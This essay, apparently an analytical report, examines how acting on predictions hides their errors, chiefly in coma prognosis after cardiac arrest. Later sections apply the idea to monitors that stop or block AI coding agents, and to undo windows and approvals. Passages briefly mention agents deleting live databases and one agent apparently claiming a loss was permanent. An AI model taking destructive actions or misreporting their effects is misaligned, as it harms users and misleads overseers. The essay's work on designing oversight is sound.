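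This imbalance could make doctors more pessimistic over time. They regularly see distressing cases in which a patient survived with devastating brain damage after a hopeful prognosis, but they never find out which patients who died after treatment was withdrawn would have recovered. But Mertens and colleagues note that sometimes treatment continues despite a poor prognosis and the patient recovers, which makes the doctors much more careful about withdrawal, at least for a while.

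A new test can look accurate because it repeats an older test's mistakes. Even if researchers hide an experimental EEG program's output from the treating doctors, the doctors still rely on older tests such as the N20. If the N20 is absent in a patient who could have recovered, and the doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies. If the EEG program also wrongly predicted a poor outcome, the researchers count the death as a correct prediction. Blinding is also rare. A review that Mertens and colleagues cite found that only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. In the others, a researcher's hunch about a new sign could have influenced the decision to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death would then have seemed to confirm the hunch.

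They also cite an estimate that the N20 test has a false positive rate of 7.7% after adjustment for withdrawal. The European guideline's figure is 0.2–0.3%, roughly thirty times lower. The adjusted figure depends on assumptions about patients who died, so it isn't necessarily closer to the truth, but the gap shows how much such assumptions can change the estimated rate.

Their claim that researchers "can never rely on" such feedback is a little too strong if it means nothing can be learned. A post-mortem can show how badly the brain was damaged, as they acknowledge, and patients elsewhere whose treatment continued can provide a comparison. But a hospital can't validate the test using only cases in which treatment was withdrawn, however many it collects.

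### Accurate models that do harm

A model trained on the 2,000 invented patients would learn that 1% of patients with the sign recover, compared with 60% of those without it. If doctors withdraw treatment from the same share of new patients as before, the recovery rates in the two groups will again be 1% and 60%, and the predictions will match the outcomes exactly.

The model also ranks patients well, with an AUC of 0.85. If doctors had treated everyone, the same sign would have had an AUC of only 0.77. Withdrawing treatment led to the deaths of 90 patients who would otherwise have survived. It also raised the AUC, because those 90 were most of the patients whose survival would have shown the model to be wrong.

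van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version of this. They consider a treatment that every patient used to get, and a hospital that starts reserving it for patients with a good predicted outcome. If the treatment helps everyone at least a little, the model's AUC can't fall after the change. Patients with a good prognosis do as well as before, those with a bad prognosis lose a treatment that helped them, and the gap between the groups widens.

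In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. It predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who wouldn't. The model still looks good. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, its AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 even though patients were worse off.

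The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on past patients, so a good track record before deployment offers no protection. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either it didn't change anyone's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference. The model trained on the invented patients is well calibrated both times because it only repeats what doctors were already doing.

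A model trained before doctors began withdrawing treatment would predict a 10% chance of recovery for patients who now recover only 1% of the time. That mismatch is a real warning, but the usual response is to retrain the model on recent patients, which removes the mismatch.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 puts her chance of survival at 9%. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so she doesn't get one, and she dies. When the hospital retrains the model on data from 2020 to 2025, the predicted chance for such patients drops to 0%. If artificial lungs have improved, no one finds out, because no patient of this kind is connected to one.

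The opposite can happen when a warning prompts people to act. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and a hospital might drop it for that reason. So a drop in measured accuracy can be a good sign if the flag means "act now", just as a rise can be a bad sign if it means "stop".

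The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real practice is more complicated, and researchers can't tell from a change in AUC alone whether a model did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which care teams see the predictions and compare how the teams' patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues agree, but point out that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

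### Asking experts about patients who died

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have lived. They used the records of 2,391 people who arrived comatose at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 were declared brain dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died, and it is unknown what would have happened if their treatment had continued.

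Of the patients who died, 867 had treatment withdrawn because doctors expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included this second group because doctors who expected a poor outcome might have limited treatment, for example by not offering dialysis.

Thirty-eight international experts met by video in groups of three or four. They saw a structured summary of each case with the original brain scans and EEGs, and could ask for more details. Each expert then independently estimated how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital alive. The process took 1,032 hours of expert time and produced 4,381 estimates.

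| Threshold for the chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts disagreed | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

Elmer and colleagues conclude that experts believed most of these patients had some potential to recover, counting the 913 (64%) for whom at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. That share depends partly on the size of the panel, since ten experts per case would have included a lone optimist more often than three. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, because in 19% of cases the highest and lowest estimates were at least three steps apart on a seven-step scale, which is the difference between "no chance" and "small chance".

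The experts were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. When they saw 34 cases again at least a year later, the typical difference was zero steps. They also recognised patients who had done well. Among 30 such cases, mixed in without warning, no estimate was below 25%. But the experts saw those patients' records right up to discharge, so the cases were probably easy. Because all 30 had recovered, the check couldn't show whether the experts were too hopeful about patients who would never have woken.

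The experts may equally have been too pessimistic. They knew how each patient had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken predictions. A panel can correct for one doctor's bad judgement, but not for an error shared by the whole profession. Staff at the hospital that had treated the patients gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders did.

The timing suggests that some decisions came too early. Patients who woke up took a median of 47 hours, and a quarter took more than 91. Yet a quarter of the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 37 hours. *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Clive, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Boston hospitals. Of 938 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 444 (47%) died after withdrawal, 189 of them within three days of admission.

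### Comparing patients whose treatment continued

Actual outcomes would be better evidence than opinions. In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors hardly ever withdraw treatment, so patients' outcomes there give some idea of what would have happened elsewhere if treatment had continued. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this to test the European rule that two bad signs make a poor outcome very likely.

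The researchers started with 497 patients from two large international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest. Using details such as age, the length of the arrest and the number of bad signs, they calculated each patient's *propensity score*, the estimated probability that doctors would withdraw treatment from such a patient. They then paired these patients with Korean or Italian controls who had similar scores and exactly the same number of bad signs, and compared the pairs after six months.

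| Matched pairs | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome in controls | Controls who survived with a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korean controls | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italian controls | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 (25%) |
| All patients, Korean controls | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| All patients, Italian controls | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

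The result for two or more signs is reassuring. None of the 413 controls with two signs, matched or not, had a good outcome. By the same reasoning as for zero false positives, the true chance of a good outcome is probably below about 0.7%. So when doctors follow the rule, most of the prophecies seem to be operative. Withdrawal in this group mainly prevented survival with severe disability.

The other result is more troubling than the abstract makes it sound. The abstract gives 18–26% as the share of controls *with an indeterminate prognosis* who did well, but in the results those percentages cover all the matched controls, including those with two or more signs. None of the latter recovered. Taking them out leaves 148 Korean and 94 Italian controls, of whom 55 (37%) and 43 (46%) had a good outcome. (Some of these controls had fewer than two tests, so not all of them had reassuring results.)

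The same applies to the study's estimate that up to 18% of indeterminate patients might have recovered without withdrawal, which Smith and colleagues quoted in their study of the Australian hospital. The calculation behind it gives 85 to 88 expected good outcomes among all 497 patients. If these all fall among the roughly 190 patients without two recorded signs, as the other results imply, the expected rate of good outcomes in that group is about 45%. This rough figure makes withdrawal on weak evidence look far more dangerous than 18% does.

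Waiting longer didn't solve the problem. When doctors withdrew treatment before the median time of 143 hours, 71% of the patients had two signs, compared with 54% when they withdrew it later. Good outcomes were correspondingly more common among the later group's controls (23–30%, against 10–15% for the earlier group's). After a week of coma, doctors and families may have given up without the evidence the rule requires.

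Matching can't rule out other differences between the patients. The trials mostly enrolled people whose arrests had a cardiac cause, while the Korean and Italian studies included all causes. Lagebrant and colleagues found a Korean match for only 60% of the patients and an Italian one for 33%, and few controls had very high propensity scores. They also estimate that if treatment had continued, another 61 to 95 of the 497 patients would have survived with a poor outcome, which some of them would not have wanted.

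The two studies are hard to reconcile. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that about 17–18% of the patients would have regained their independence. In Elmer and colleagues' study, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 10% or more in only 14% of cases, even though recovery there meant only waking up and leaving hospital alive. The patients in Elmer's study may have been sicker, since they included people dying of organ failure and many who died within three days. Or the experts may have been too pessimistic, as the argument about hidden mistakes would predict.

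### Withdrawal in the dead-end data

Dead-end discovery has the same problem with its labels. Fatemi and colleagues define death as the last recorded point in the chart of a patient who did not survive. They write that this point can come hours or days before biological death, and that it includes cases where staff disconnect equipment or a patient asks for treatment to stop. The step into that point gets a reward of −1, just as if every treatment had failed.

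Withdrawal isn't one of the 25 treatments the networks can choose or avoid. They therefore learn it as something that happens to patients in a certain condition, like a complication. Suppose the best continued care would leave a patient with a 10% risk of death, and staff stop treatment for 20% of such patients regardless of who would live. Even a perfect network would learn a risk of

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.28.

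Her value would be −0.28, past the red threshold of −0.25, even though she has a 90% chance of surviving if treatment continues. Her flag would partly be a prediction of what her doctors and family will decide.

Withdrawal can also distort the flags on treatments. When staff move a patient to comfort care, they stop the vasopressor, and she dies soon afterwards. A network could learn that giving no vasopressor is deadly for patients in that condition, when staff stopped the drug because they had already decided to let her die. This error would favour more aggressive treatment, so not all the bias from withdrawal is towards giving up.

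Fatemi and colleagues present the charts of three patients as examples. All three died, and each patient's notes mention comfort care. The second patient had necrotic tissue in the abdominal wall and severe acidosis, and was on the maximum dose of vasopressor, when the family asked for comfort care about eight hours after the last excerpt. The third had liver failure, and staff planned to remove the breathing tube. These patients may well have been beyond saving, but a network trained on such deaths gets the same label whether or not the patient could have been saved.

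It is unclear how many of the 1,881 deaths in the data followed such a decision. Some of these deaths may have been left out of the data. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) describes how an earlier project on sepsis treatment, the AI Clinician, excluded patients who had probably moved to comfort care. They had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recording, and died within the next 24 hours. Subramanian and Killian, in *MIMIC-III Sepsis Cohort Extraction*, adapted that project's code for the dead-end study with minimal changes, so their data may share the exclusion. Even if it does, the rule can't identify withdrawal of treatment from patients who never received a vasopressor, and they made up 71% of the patients in the dead-end data.

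Researchers could try to find the remaining cases in the clinical notes. Clive and colleagues trained a program to do this for cardiac arrest patients, partly on the same database, and it identified 97% of the deaths that followed withdrawal. But a version trained only on one hospital's notes identified 17% of the cases at the other hospitals, partly because staff there described withdrawal in different words. Once researchers know which deaths followed withdrawal, they can censor those outcomes, which means treating them as unknown.

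Another approach is to stop using death as the training signal. *medR* (2026) argues that survival is a noisy guide to good treatment, because a robust patient can survive poor care and a very sick one can die despite the best care. It rewards signs that a patient is stabilising and uses mortality only to evaluate the finished policy. Decisions to withdraw treatment can still distort that evaluation, because a policy could score well by agreeing with doctors about whose treatment to withdraw.

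### Stopped runs and blocked actions

A monitor that stops AI agents creates the same kind of gap. Suppose a company's monitor ends a coding agent's run whenever it predicts that the task is beyond recovery, and the logs count every stopped run as a failure. The monitor's warnings will then always seem right, even if it stops runs at random.

Blocked actions are harder to label, because the label depends on how the company counts them. If a monitor blocks a command to delete a database, the database survives, and the block may have prevented a disaster or only delayed routine cleanup. A company that counts every block as a disaster prevented will count needless blocks as correct. If it counts only damage that occurred, the blocks that prevented disasters will look like false alarms, just as successful treatment makes the blood pressure model's correct predictions look wrong.

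Some of these labels are easier to check than a prognosis. Someone can find out whether a backup exists without deleting anything. They can also test an agent's claim that a loss is permanent by trying to recover what was lost, as Lemkin did with the Replit database.

When no one can look up the answer, the company could ask people to judge the cases, as Elmer and colleagues did. Raters disagree about software too, as Sufi's second look at the tool ratings showed. But a company can test its raters in a way a hospital can't, by restarting failed runs, as Shen and colleagues did, to learn which were recoverable. It could then give raters a mixture of recoverable and hopeless runs to see who is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

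A second remedy is to look at cases where nobody acts on the flag. For comatose patients, that means going to another country, where the patients may differ in other ways. A company can run the monitor silently on a random selection of its agents, so that the groups differ only by chance. It can also run van Amsterdam and colleagues' trial, showing the warnings to some teams and not others, and measure completed tasks and damage instead of correct predictions. If the teams' agents do thousands of tasks a week, this might take days rather than years.

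The most direct remedy is to continue a random share of the flagged cases. Developers of Go-playing programs have done this for years. A program that learns by playing against itself resigns when it predicts a loss, which saves computing time. To check that it isn't resigning too early, the developers turn resignation off in a small share of games, such as 5%, and count how many it wins after the point where it would have resigned.

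The same approach would expose the error in the invented hospital. If a monitor flags 1,000 runs, the company continues 50 of them at random, and the true chance of success is 10%, about five will succeed. Five successes in 50 give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 22%, which is wide but excludes the 1% in the records. The choice has to be random because engineers who continue the runs that look promising would repeat the doctors' selection.

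Randomly assigning patients to continued treatment would be very hard to justify in medicine. Mertens and colleagues argue that keeping a patient alive against a credible poor prognosis, just to test the prediction, may leave her in the condition everyone wanted to spare her. That objection is much weaker for indeterminate patients, because doctors should already keep treating them under the guideline. Hospitals that followed it would protect those patients and also collect some of the missing outcomes.

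| Remedy | Comatose patients | Stopped runs in a safe copy | Irreversible actions on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Possible, but most estimates can't be checked | Possible, and restarts can check the estimates | Possible, with checks only on a copy |
| Comparison group where nobody acts on the flag | Only in other hospitals or countries | Possible, with random assignment | Too dangerous |
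| Continuing a random share | Hard to justify after a credible poor prognosis | Possible, for the cost of computing time | Too dangerous |
| Trying both choices on the same case | Impossible | Possible if someone can rebuild the situation | Only on a copy |

AI's advantage therefore depends on having a copy with no connection to real customers, accounts or servers. A copied database will show what a deletion destroys, but not whether a supplier would have returned a mistaken payment or how a customer would have reacted to a message. Shen and colleagues couldn't rebuild every run even for self-contained coding tasks, and a week of an agent's dealings with outside companies would be much harder to copy. If nobody can copy the situation and the action is irreversible, a company has no more right to let 5% of flagged actions through than a doctor has to experiment on patients.

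When the company retrains its monitor, it also has to weight the continued runs correctly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. With random continuation, the company can calculate the weights. If it continues 5% of flagged runs, each continued run gets a weight of 20, because it represents 20 flagged runs, and the stopped runs get a weight of zero. Otherwise, out of 1,000 flagged runs, the 950 that the company stopped and labelled as failures would outweigh the 50 whose outcomes it observed.

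## Late outcomes: when to warn and when to wait

Even when treatment continues after a flag, doctors may not learn for months whether the flag was right. Benghanem and colleagues recommend waiting at least three months after a cardiac arrest to judge the outcome, because some patients keep improving after they leave intensive care. Others die late. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 German patients for a year, and eight died after more than six months.

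Doctors have to decide about treatment long before that. They can wait a few days for better evidence, but some of the evidence they already have loses its value in the meantime.

### Signs that appear and fade

Under the 72-hour rule, doctors wait three days after a cardiac arrest to interpret the signs, but some of the signs have begun to disappear by then. In a large study that Benghanem and colleagues cite, 47% of the patients who later did badly had a suppressed or burst-suppressed EEG at 12 hours, compared with 30% at 24 hours and 22% at 36 hours. The pattern hardly ever appeared in patients who recovered, so it remained strong evidence of a bad outcome. But a hospital that first recorded an EEG on day three would miss many patients whom an earlier recording would have identified.

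An EEG recorded just after the heart restarts is also unreliable, because it can be almost flat in people who will wake up as soon as their sedation ends. Benghanem and colleagues therefore suggest a first EEG at about 24 hours and another at 48–72 hours if the patient isn't improving.

| Evidence | First day | Days 2–7 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed or burst-suppressed EEG (bad sign) | Sensitivity 47% at 12 hours, 30% at 24 | 22% at 36 hours, then lower | About 10% |
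| No N20 (bad sign) | Few false positives, even early | Sensitivity roughly stable | Little data, but apparently still reliable |
| Widespread damage on MRI (bad sign) | Scan may look normal | Most reliable | Restricted water movement fades, and is usually gone after two weeks |
| NSE in the blood | Level at 24 hours is a poor guide | Most useful at 48–72 hours | No clear cut-off from 96 hours |
| Continuous EEG (good sign) | Specificity 86–95% at 12–24 hours | 65–78% at 72 hours | Little data |

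The last row means that 5–14% of the patients who do badly have a continuous EEG in the first day, compared with 22–35% at 72 hours. EEG activity tends to become more continuous over time in all patients, including those who will never recover. One patient in the review went from burst suppression to a continuous EEG that reacted to stimuli, and still had a poor outcome. A prediction model given the latest EEG but not the time since the arrest therefore could not distinguish a continuous EEG on the first day from one at 72 hours, even though the two are quite different evidence.

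Repeating a test can also correct an earlier wrong result. Goetze and colleagues studied 101 people who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. Of these, 33 recovered well. They compared each patient's first and last test results from the first two weeks. In the first tests, missing eye reflexes wrongly flagged 18% of those who recovered, and the EEG wrongly flagged 10%. In the last tests, the rates were 3% and 0%.

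One of these patients met the two-sign standard in the first week, with missing reflexes and a bad EEG. Both signs were gone by the second week, and the patient recovered. The same two signs had misled researchers in the pooled cardiac arrest data, probably because of lingering sedation.

### Late awakening

Most people who wake up after a cardiac arrest do so early. Among those who were not cooled to protect the brain, 64–88% woke within 72 hours and the other 12–36% took longer, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*.

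*Delayed awakening after cardiac arrest* (Paul, Bougouin and colleagues, 2016) reports that 194 of 326 patients in a Paris-region registry woke, 56 of them (29%) more than 48 hours after their sedation had stopped. Half of those 56 took longer than 93 hours. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, Kim, Oh and Lim (2026) studied 213 patients at a Seoul hospital who were still comatose at 72 hours. Only 20 of them (9%) later woke. Half of the 20 woke within 4.4 days of the arrest, but a quarter took more than 8.3 days. Of the 19 whom the researchers could assess at six months, 14 had a good outcome.

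The Paris and Seoul hospitals both used midazolam, a sedative that clears slowly, especially after cooling or when the kidneys are failing. Some patients therefore probably woke late because their sedation wore off late, and hospitals that use propofol may see less late awakening. The 9% could also be too low, because Kim and colleagues assumed that patients who died after treatment was withdrawn would never have woken.

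*Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* reports that, for the first 48 hours, late awakeners looked the same as patients who never woke. The only independent predictor of late awakening it found was a heart rhythm that an electric shock can correct. For patients who had such a rhythm, it recommends watching for at least five to seven days.

Many patients don't get that long. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* compared patients in a large trial of temperature treatment who received the formal prognosis the trial called for with patients who did not. Doctors withdrew treatment from 36% of each group, after a median of 141 hours in the first and 53 hours in the second. Some of the early withdrawals had nothing to do with the brain, but at 53 hours a patient who will wake late can look identical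 to one who will never wake.

The chance of waking eventually becomes small. Benghanem and colleagues describe patients waking up to 12–25 days after cardiac arrest, but say recovery is much less likely once a coma has lasted 25 days to a month with nothing else to explain it.

Recovery from traumatic brain injury is slower than recovery after cardiac arrest. According to *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Healy, Edlow and Bodien, 2025), function may keep improving for at least a decade after a severe injury. A study that stops at six months can therefore record a poor outcome for someone who later lives independently, and a waiting period that suits cardiac arrest may be far too short for trauma.

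### Predicting the time to awakening

Researchers can build late outcomes into a model by predicting *when* a patient will wake instead of *whether* she will. Suppose 100 patients are comatose on day three. Ten wake on day four, and that evening doctors withdraw treatment from 40 of the others. Of the 50 who remain, five wake on day five. (The numbers are invented.)

An ordinary model estimates the chance of waking at 15%, because 15 of the 100 patients woke. A time-to-event model calculates the chance separately for each day, counting only the patients who were still being treated. That chance was 10% on both days, so the chance of staying comatose through both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the chance of waking is 19%. The extra four percentage points come from the 40 patients whose treatment was withdrawn. The model censors their outcomes from the moment of withdrawal, which amounts to assuming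 that four of them would have woken on day five.

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, used this approach with 1,254 comatose patients at medical centres in Pittsburgh and Alabama, of whom 29% woke. Their model estimated how results from early examinations, scans and EEGs raised or lowered the rate of waking. It had an AUC of 0.93 on Pittsburgh patients it hadn't been trained on, and 0.83 in Alabama. They also trained an ordinary model that recorded patients as failures if their treatment was withdrawn. Its predictions were systematically more pessimistic for patients whose doctors were likely to withdraw treatment.

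That result shows that the choice of method matters, but not which method is right. The ordinary model would have made more pessimistic predictions even if doctors had withdrawn treatment only from people who could never wake.

Censoring assumes that patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have woken at the same rate as treated patients with the same recorded features. But doctors may withdraw treatment because of something the records leave out. Healy and colleagues simulated this problem with 10,000 data sets of 500 brain trauma patients. In every scenario, 27.5% of patients would have had a good outcome if nobody's treatment had been withdrawn. The table shows the estimates from three methods. Reweighting, which gives extra weight to treated patients who resemble those whose treatment was withdrawn, depends on the same assumption as censoring.

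| What withdrawal depended on | Leave withdrawn patients out | Count them as poor outcomes | Reweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Six recorded features | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Six recorded features and one unrecorded | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| A poor outcome, which doctors always foresaw | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |

Reweighting did well except when doctors knew something important that the data didn't contain. The size of these errors depends on the settings Healy and colleagues chose, so the third row doesn't prove that unrecorded features are harmless in real hospitals.

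Real decisions seem to fall between the extremes. Goetze and colleagues excluded 39 patients because doctors withdrew their treatment early, and later looked at their test results. The N20 was missing in 48% of those tested, compared with 7% of patients who did badly despite continued treatment and none of those who recovered. Doctors were clearly withdrawing treatment from sicker patients, but partly because of signs that a model can include. However, if doctors withdraw treatment from nearly everyone without an N20, the model has hardly any treated patients of that kind to learn from.

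It may be better to record a failure only for withdrawn patients with two bad signs, and "unknown" for the rest. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two bad signs recovered, so a failure is probably close to the truth for withdrawn patients with the same signs. "Unknown" is more accurate for the others.

*Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2023) treats withdrawal of life support as a separate outcome. It estimates whether awakening, withdrawal or death from another cause would come first for each of 922 patients, and updates the estimates as more EEG data arrive. Because the final prediction is meant to help decide whether to withdraw life support, it assumes that treatment continues. In a simplified version of the calculation, a patient with a 30% chance of waking first, a 20% chance of dying first and a 50%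 chance of withdrawal would have a 30/(30 + 20) = 60% chance of waking if treatment continued.

The 60% is too high if the withdrawn half would mostly have died, so the method still needs the assumption behind censoring. It does show where that assumption matters most, because a high estimated chance of withdrawal means few similar patients had a known outcome. An older statistical model using only the latest hour of EEG was as accurate as a neural network using far more of the recording.

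### Agreeing when to look again

Intensive care teams also use *time-limited trials* for decisions they can't yet make, as *Admission to intensive care* describes. The team and the patient or family agree to treat for a fixed period, then continue if the patient has responded and withdraw treatment if it is failing. This gives the family time to understand what is happening, and the patient's response provides evidence that nobody had on the first day.

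The best outcome data come from a project at three public hospitals in California, which trained staff to offer time-limited trials by default to patients at risk of receiving treatment that wouldn't help them. GeriPal's *Time Limited Trials in the ICU* reports that patients afterwards spent 7.4 days in intensive care, down from 8.7, and had fewer invasive procedures. The project included 209 patients and did not randomize them. Length of stay also can't show whether the trials ended at the right time, since a hospital can shorten stays by giving up too soon.

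Other evidence is limited. *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (Rußwurm, 2025) found 19 empirical studies, while an earlier review, *Time limited trials for patients with critical illness*, found only one that prospectively compared a time-limited trial programme with usual care. The earlier review also notes that prognosis becomes clearer with time for some patients, so waiting doesn't always help.

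Hospitals may not use these trials much, or may not write them down. *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* found them in 69 (about 1%) of 5,475 notes from 21 hospitals. The PAIR Center at the University of Pennsylvania is now studying how five hospitals carry them out and what happens to the patients.

The length of a trial should depend on when useful evidence will arrive. Three days may be enough to see whether failing lungs respond to treatment, but for a comatose patient on midazolam, a three-day trial would end just as the evidence was becoming more reliable.

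### When a wait is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that new evidence will change the decision, *L* the loss avoided when it does, and *C* the cost of the wait. Waiting is worth it when

*q* × *L* > *C*.

If no result could change the decision, *q* is zero and there is no reason to delay. *C* includes the burden of treatment, the use of a bed, and any chance of rescue lost during the wait.

Suppose a patient has exactly one bad sign a week after her cardiac arrest, and her family and doctors are inclined to stop treatment. In Goetze and colleagues' study, 18 patients were in this position and 5 recovered. In 4 of the 5, the sign had gone by the second week. If her doctors wait a week and continue treatment if the sign clears, they have about a 4 in 18 chance (22%) of saving a recovery that stopping now would lose. The wait is worth it if a lost recovery is more than 4.5 times as bad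 as a week of pointless intensive care. Few people would put the ratio lower than that. (The calculation leaves out the longer treatment of patients whose sign clears but who never recover.)

The case for waiting another week is much weaker when a patient has two bad signs. One of 15 such patients recovered in the German study, and none of the 413 in the Korean and Italian studies did. The studies used somewhat different cut-offs, but together they suggest a chance of recovery of about 1 in 430. To justify waiting, a lost recovery would have to be hundreds of times as bad as the extra week, and some patients would not have wanted that week.

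A rescue that must start early works the other way round. Suppose 1,000 patients with septic shock might have a hole in the bowel, and 200 of them do. Immediate surgery saves 80% of those 200. Waiting six hours would show for certain who needs it, but by then surgery saves only 50%. An unnecessary operation kills 2% of the patients who have it. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Operate on everyone now | Wait six hours, then operate if needed |
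|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 who need surgery | 40 | 100 |
| Deaths among the 800 who don't | 16 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 56 | 100 |

Waiting would change the decision for 800 patients and prevent 16 deaths, but it would cost 60 others their lives. Surgeons should operate at once even though four in five of the operations are unnecessary. If *x* is the chance that a patient needs surgery, the two choices are equally good when

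0.30*x* = 0.02(1 − *x*), so *x* ≈ 6%.

For the first patient, suppose a lost recovery is 100 times as bad as a pointless week of treatment, and waiting a week reveals four in five of the recoveries. Treatment should then continue until the chance of recovery is below 1/(100 × 0.8), or 1.25%. Her doctors would need to be almost 99% sure she won't recover before stopping, while the surgeons should act when they are only 6% sure.

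The thresholds are so far apart because continuing treatment preserves the first patient's options, while delay takes away the surgical patients' best option. An earlier flag, such as the ten-hour lead of the risk-sensitive version of dead-end discovery, can therefore be worth many false alarms if it prompts a rescue. Using the same flag to stop treatment would mean making that decision on less evidence.

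### Buying time in software

The harm from a software action can also come to light long after the action. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' code, deleted the live database by mistake. According to the company's account, staff then discovered that their regular backups had been failing and that the emails meant to warn them had never arrived. The backup failure had done no visible harm until then. They restored a copy about six hours old, which an engineer happened to have made by hand.

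An AI agent could cause the same kind of fault by changing a backup setting. If its log shows "success" and nobody complains for a week, a company might train its monitor to treat the change as harmless. That would repeat the mistake of recording a patient whose treatment was withdrawn as a failure, except that the unknown outcome would be recorded as good instead of bad. The company should record the outcome as unknown until enough time has passed for such faults to surface.

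An *undo window* delays the irreversible part of an action so that late evidence can still change the result. Gmail can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough to notice a wrong address but not a wrong price that the customer will query next week. Amazon's cloud service for encryption keys has a window of 7 to 30 days, because destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable. The service blocks the key during the window and destroys it at the end. Any program that still needs the key stops working once it is blocked, which gives its owner a reason to cancel the deletion.

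Blocking the key makes the wait more useful because it reveals evidence that would otherwise arrive too late. Keeping a hidden copy of a deleted database has the same benefit only if programs immediately lose access to the original. With even a one-day recovery window, PocketOS would not have had to rely on its host's disaster backups.

The rule for waiting can also set the length of a window. Suppose keeping a deleted database costs $50 a month and losing one that somebody needs costs $100,000. If people discover in the first month that 1 deletion in 500 was a mistake, that month of storage saves an average of $200 per deletion and is worth paying for. If they discover only another 1 in 5,000 in the second month, that month of storage saves an average of $20 per deletion, which is less than it costs.

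Zhai and colleagues propose two other ways to make late corrections easier. Designers can put a task's irreversible steps last, and they can give each tool a command that compensates for its effects. When a user changes the instructions partway through, the agent finds the earliest hard-to-undo step that conflicts with them, reverses the work from that step onward and keeps everything before it. In 1,008 runs with one model, this gave results about as good as starting again, while discarding about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. But the tools were simulated, so no real customer or colleague had relied on the work that the agent reversed.

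Sometimes waiting does irreversible harm. If an agent finds that a password has leaked, waiting 30 days to cancel it would give a thief that long to use it. Amazon's design avoids this by blocking the key immediately and delaying only its destruction. A company can often split an action in the same way, for example by freezing an account today and deleting it next month.

Pausing an agent in response to a flag usually does little harm and can be undone, but not if the agent is halfway through moving records between two databases and customers are already using both. A long pause could leave orders in one database and the matching payments in the other, and each new order would make the two harder to reconcile. A monitor for that agent should raise the alarm before the move begins. Once the move is under way, finishing it may be safer than waiting for more evidence.

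## What people do with a warning: overrides and approvals

An accurate, well-timed warning changes nothing if the person who sees it dismisses it. Hospitals have long dealt with this problem, mostly with the alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Acting against a warning, such as by prescribing the drug anyway, is called an *override*. People who supervise AI agents face a similar choice each time an agent asks permission to run a command.

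### Drug alerts

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as two drugs that interact dangerously. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

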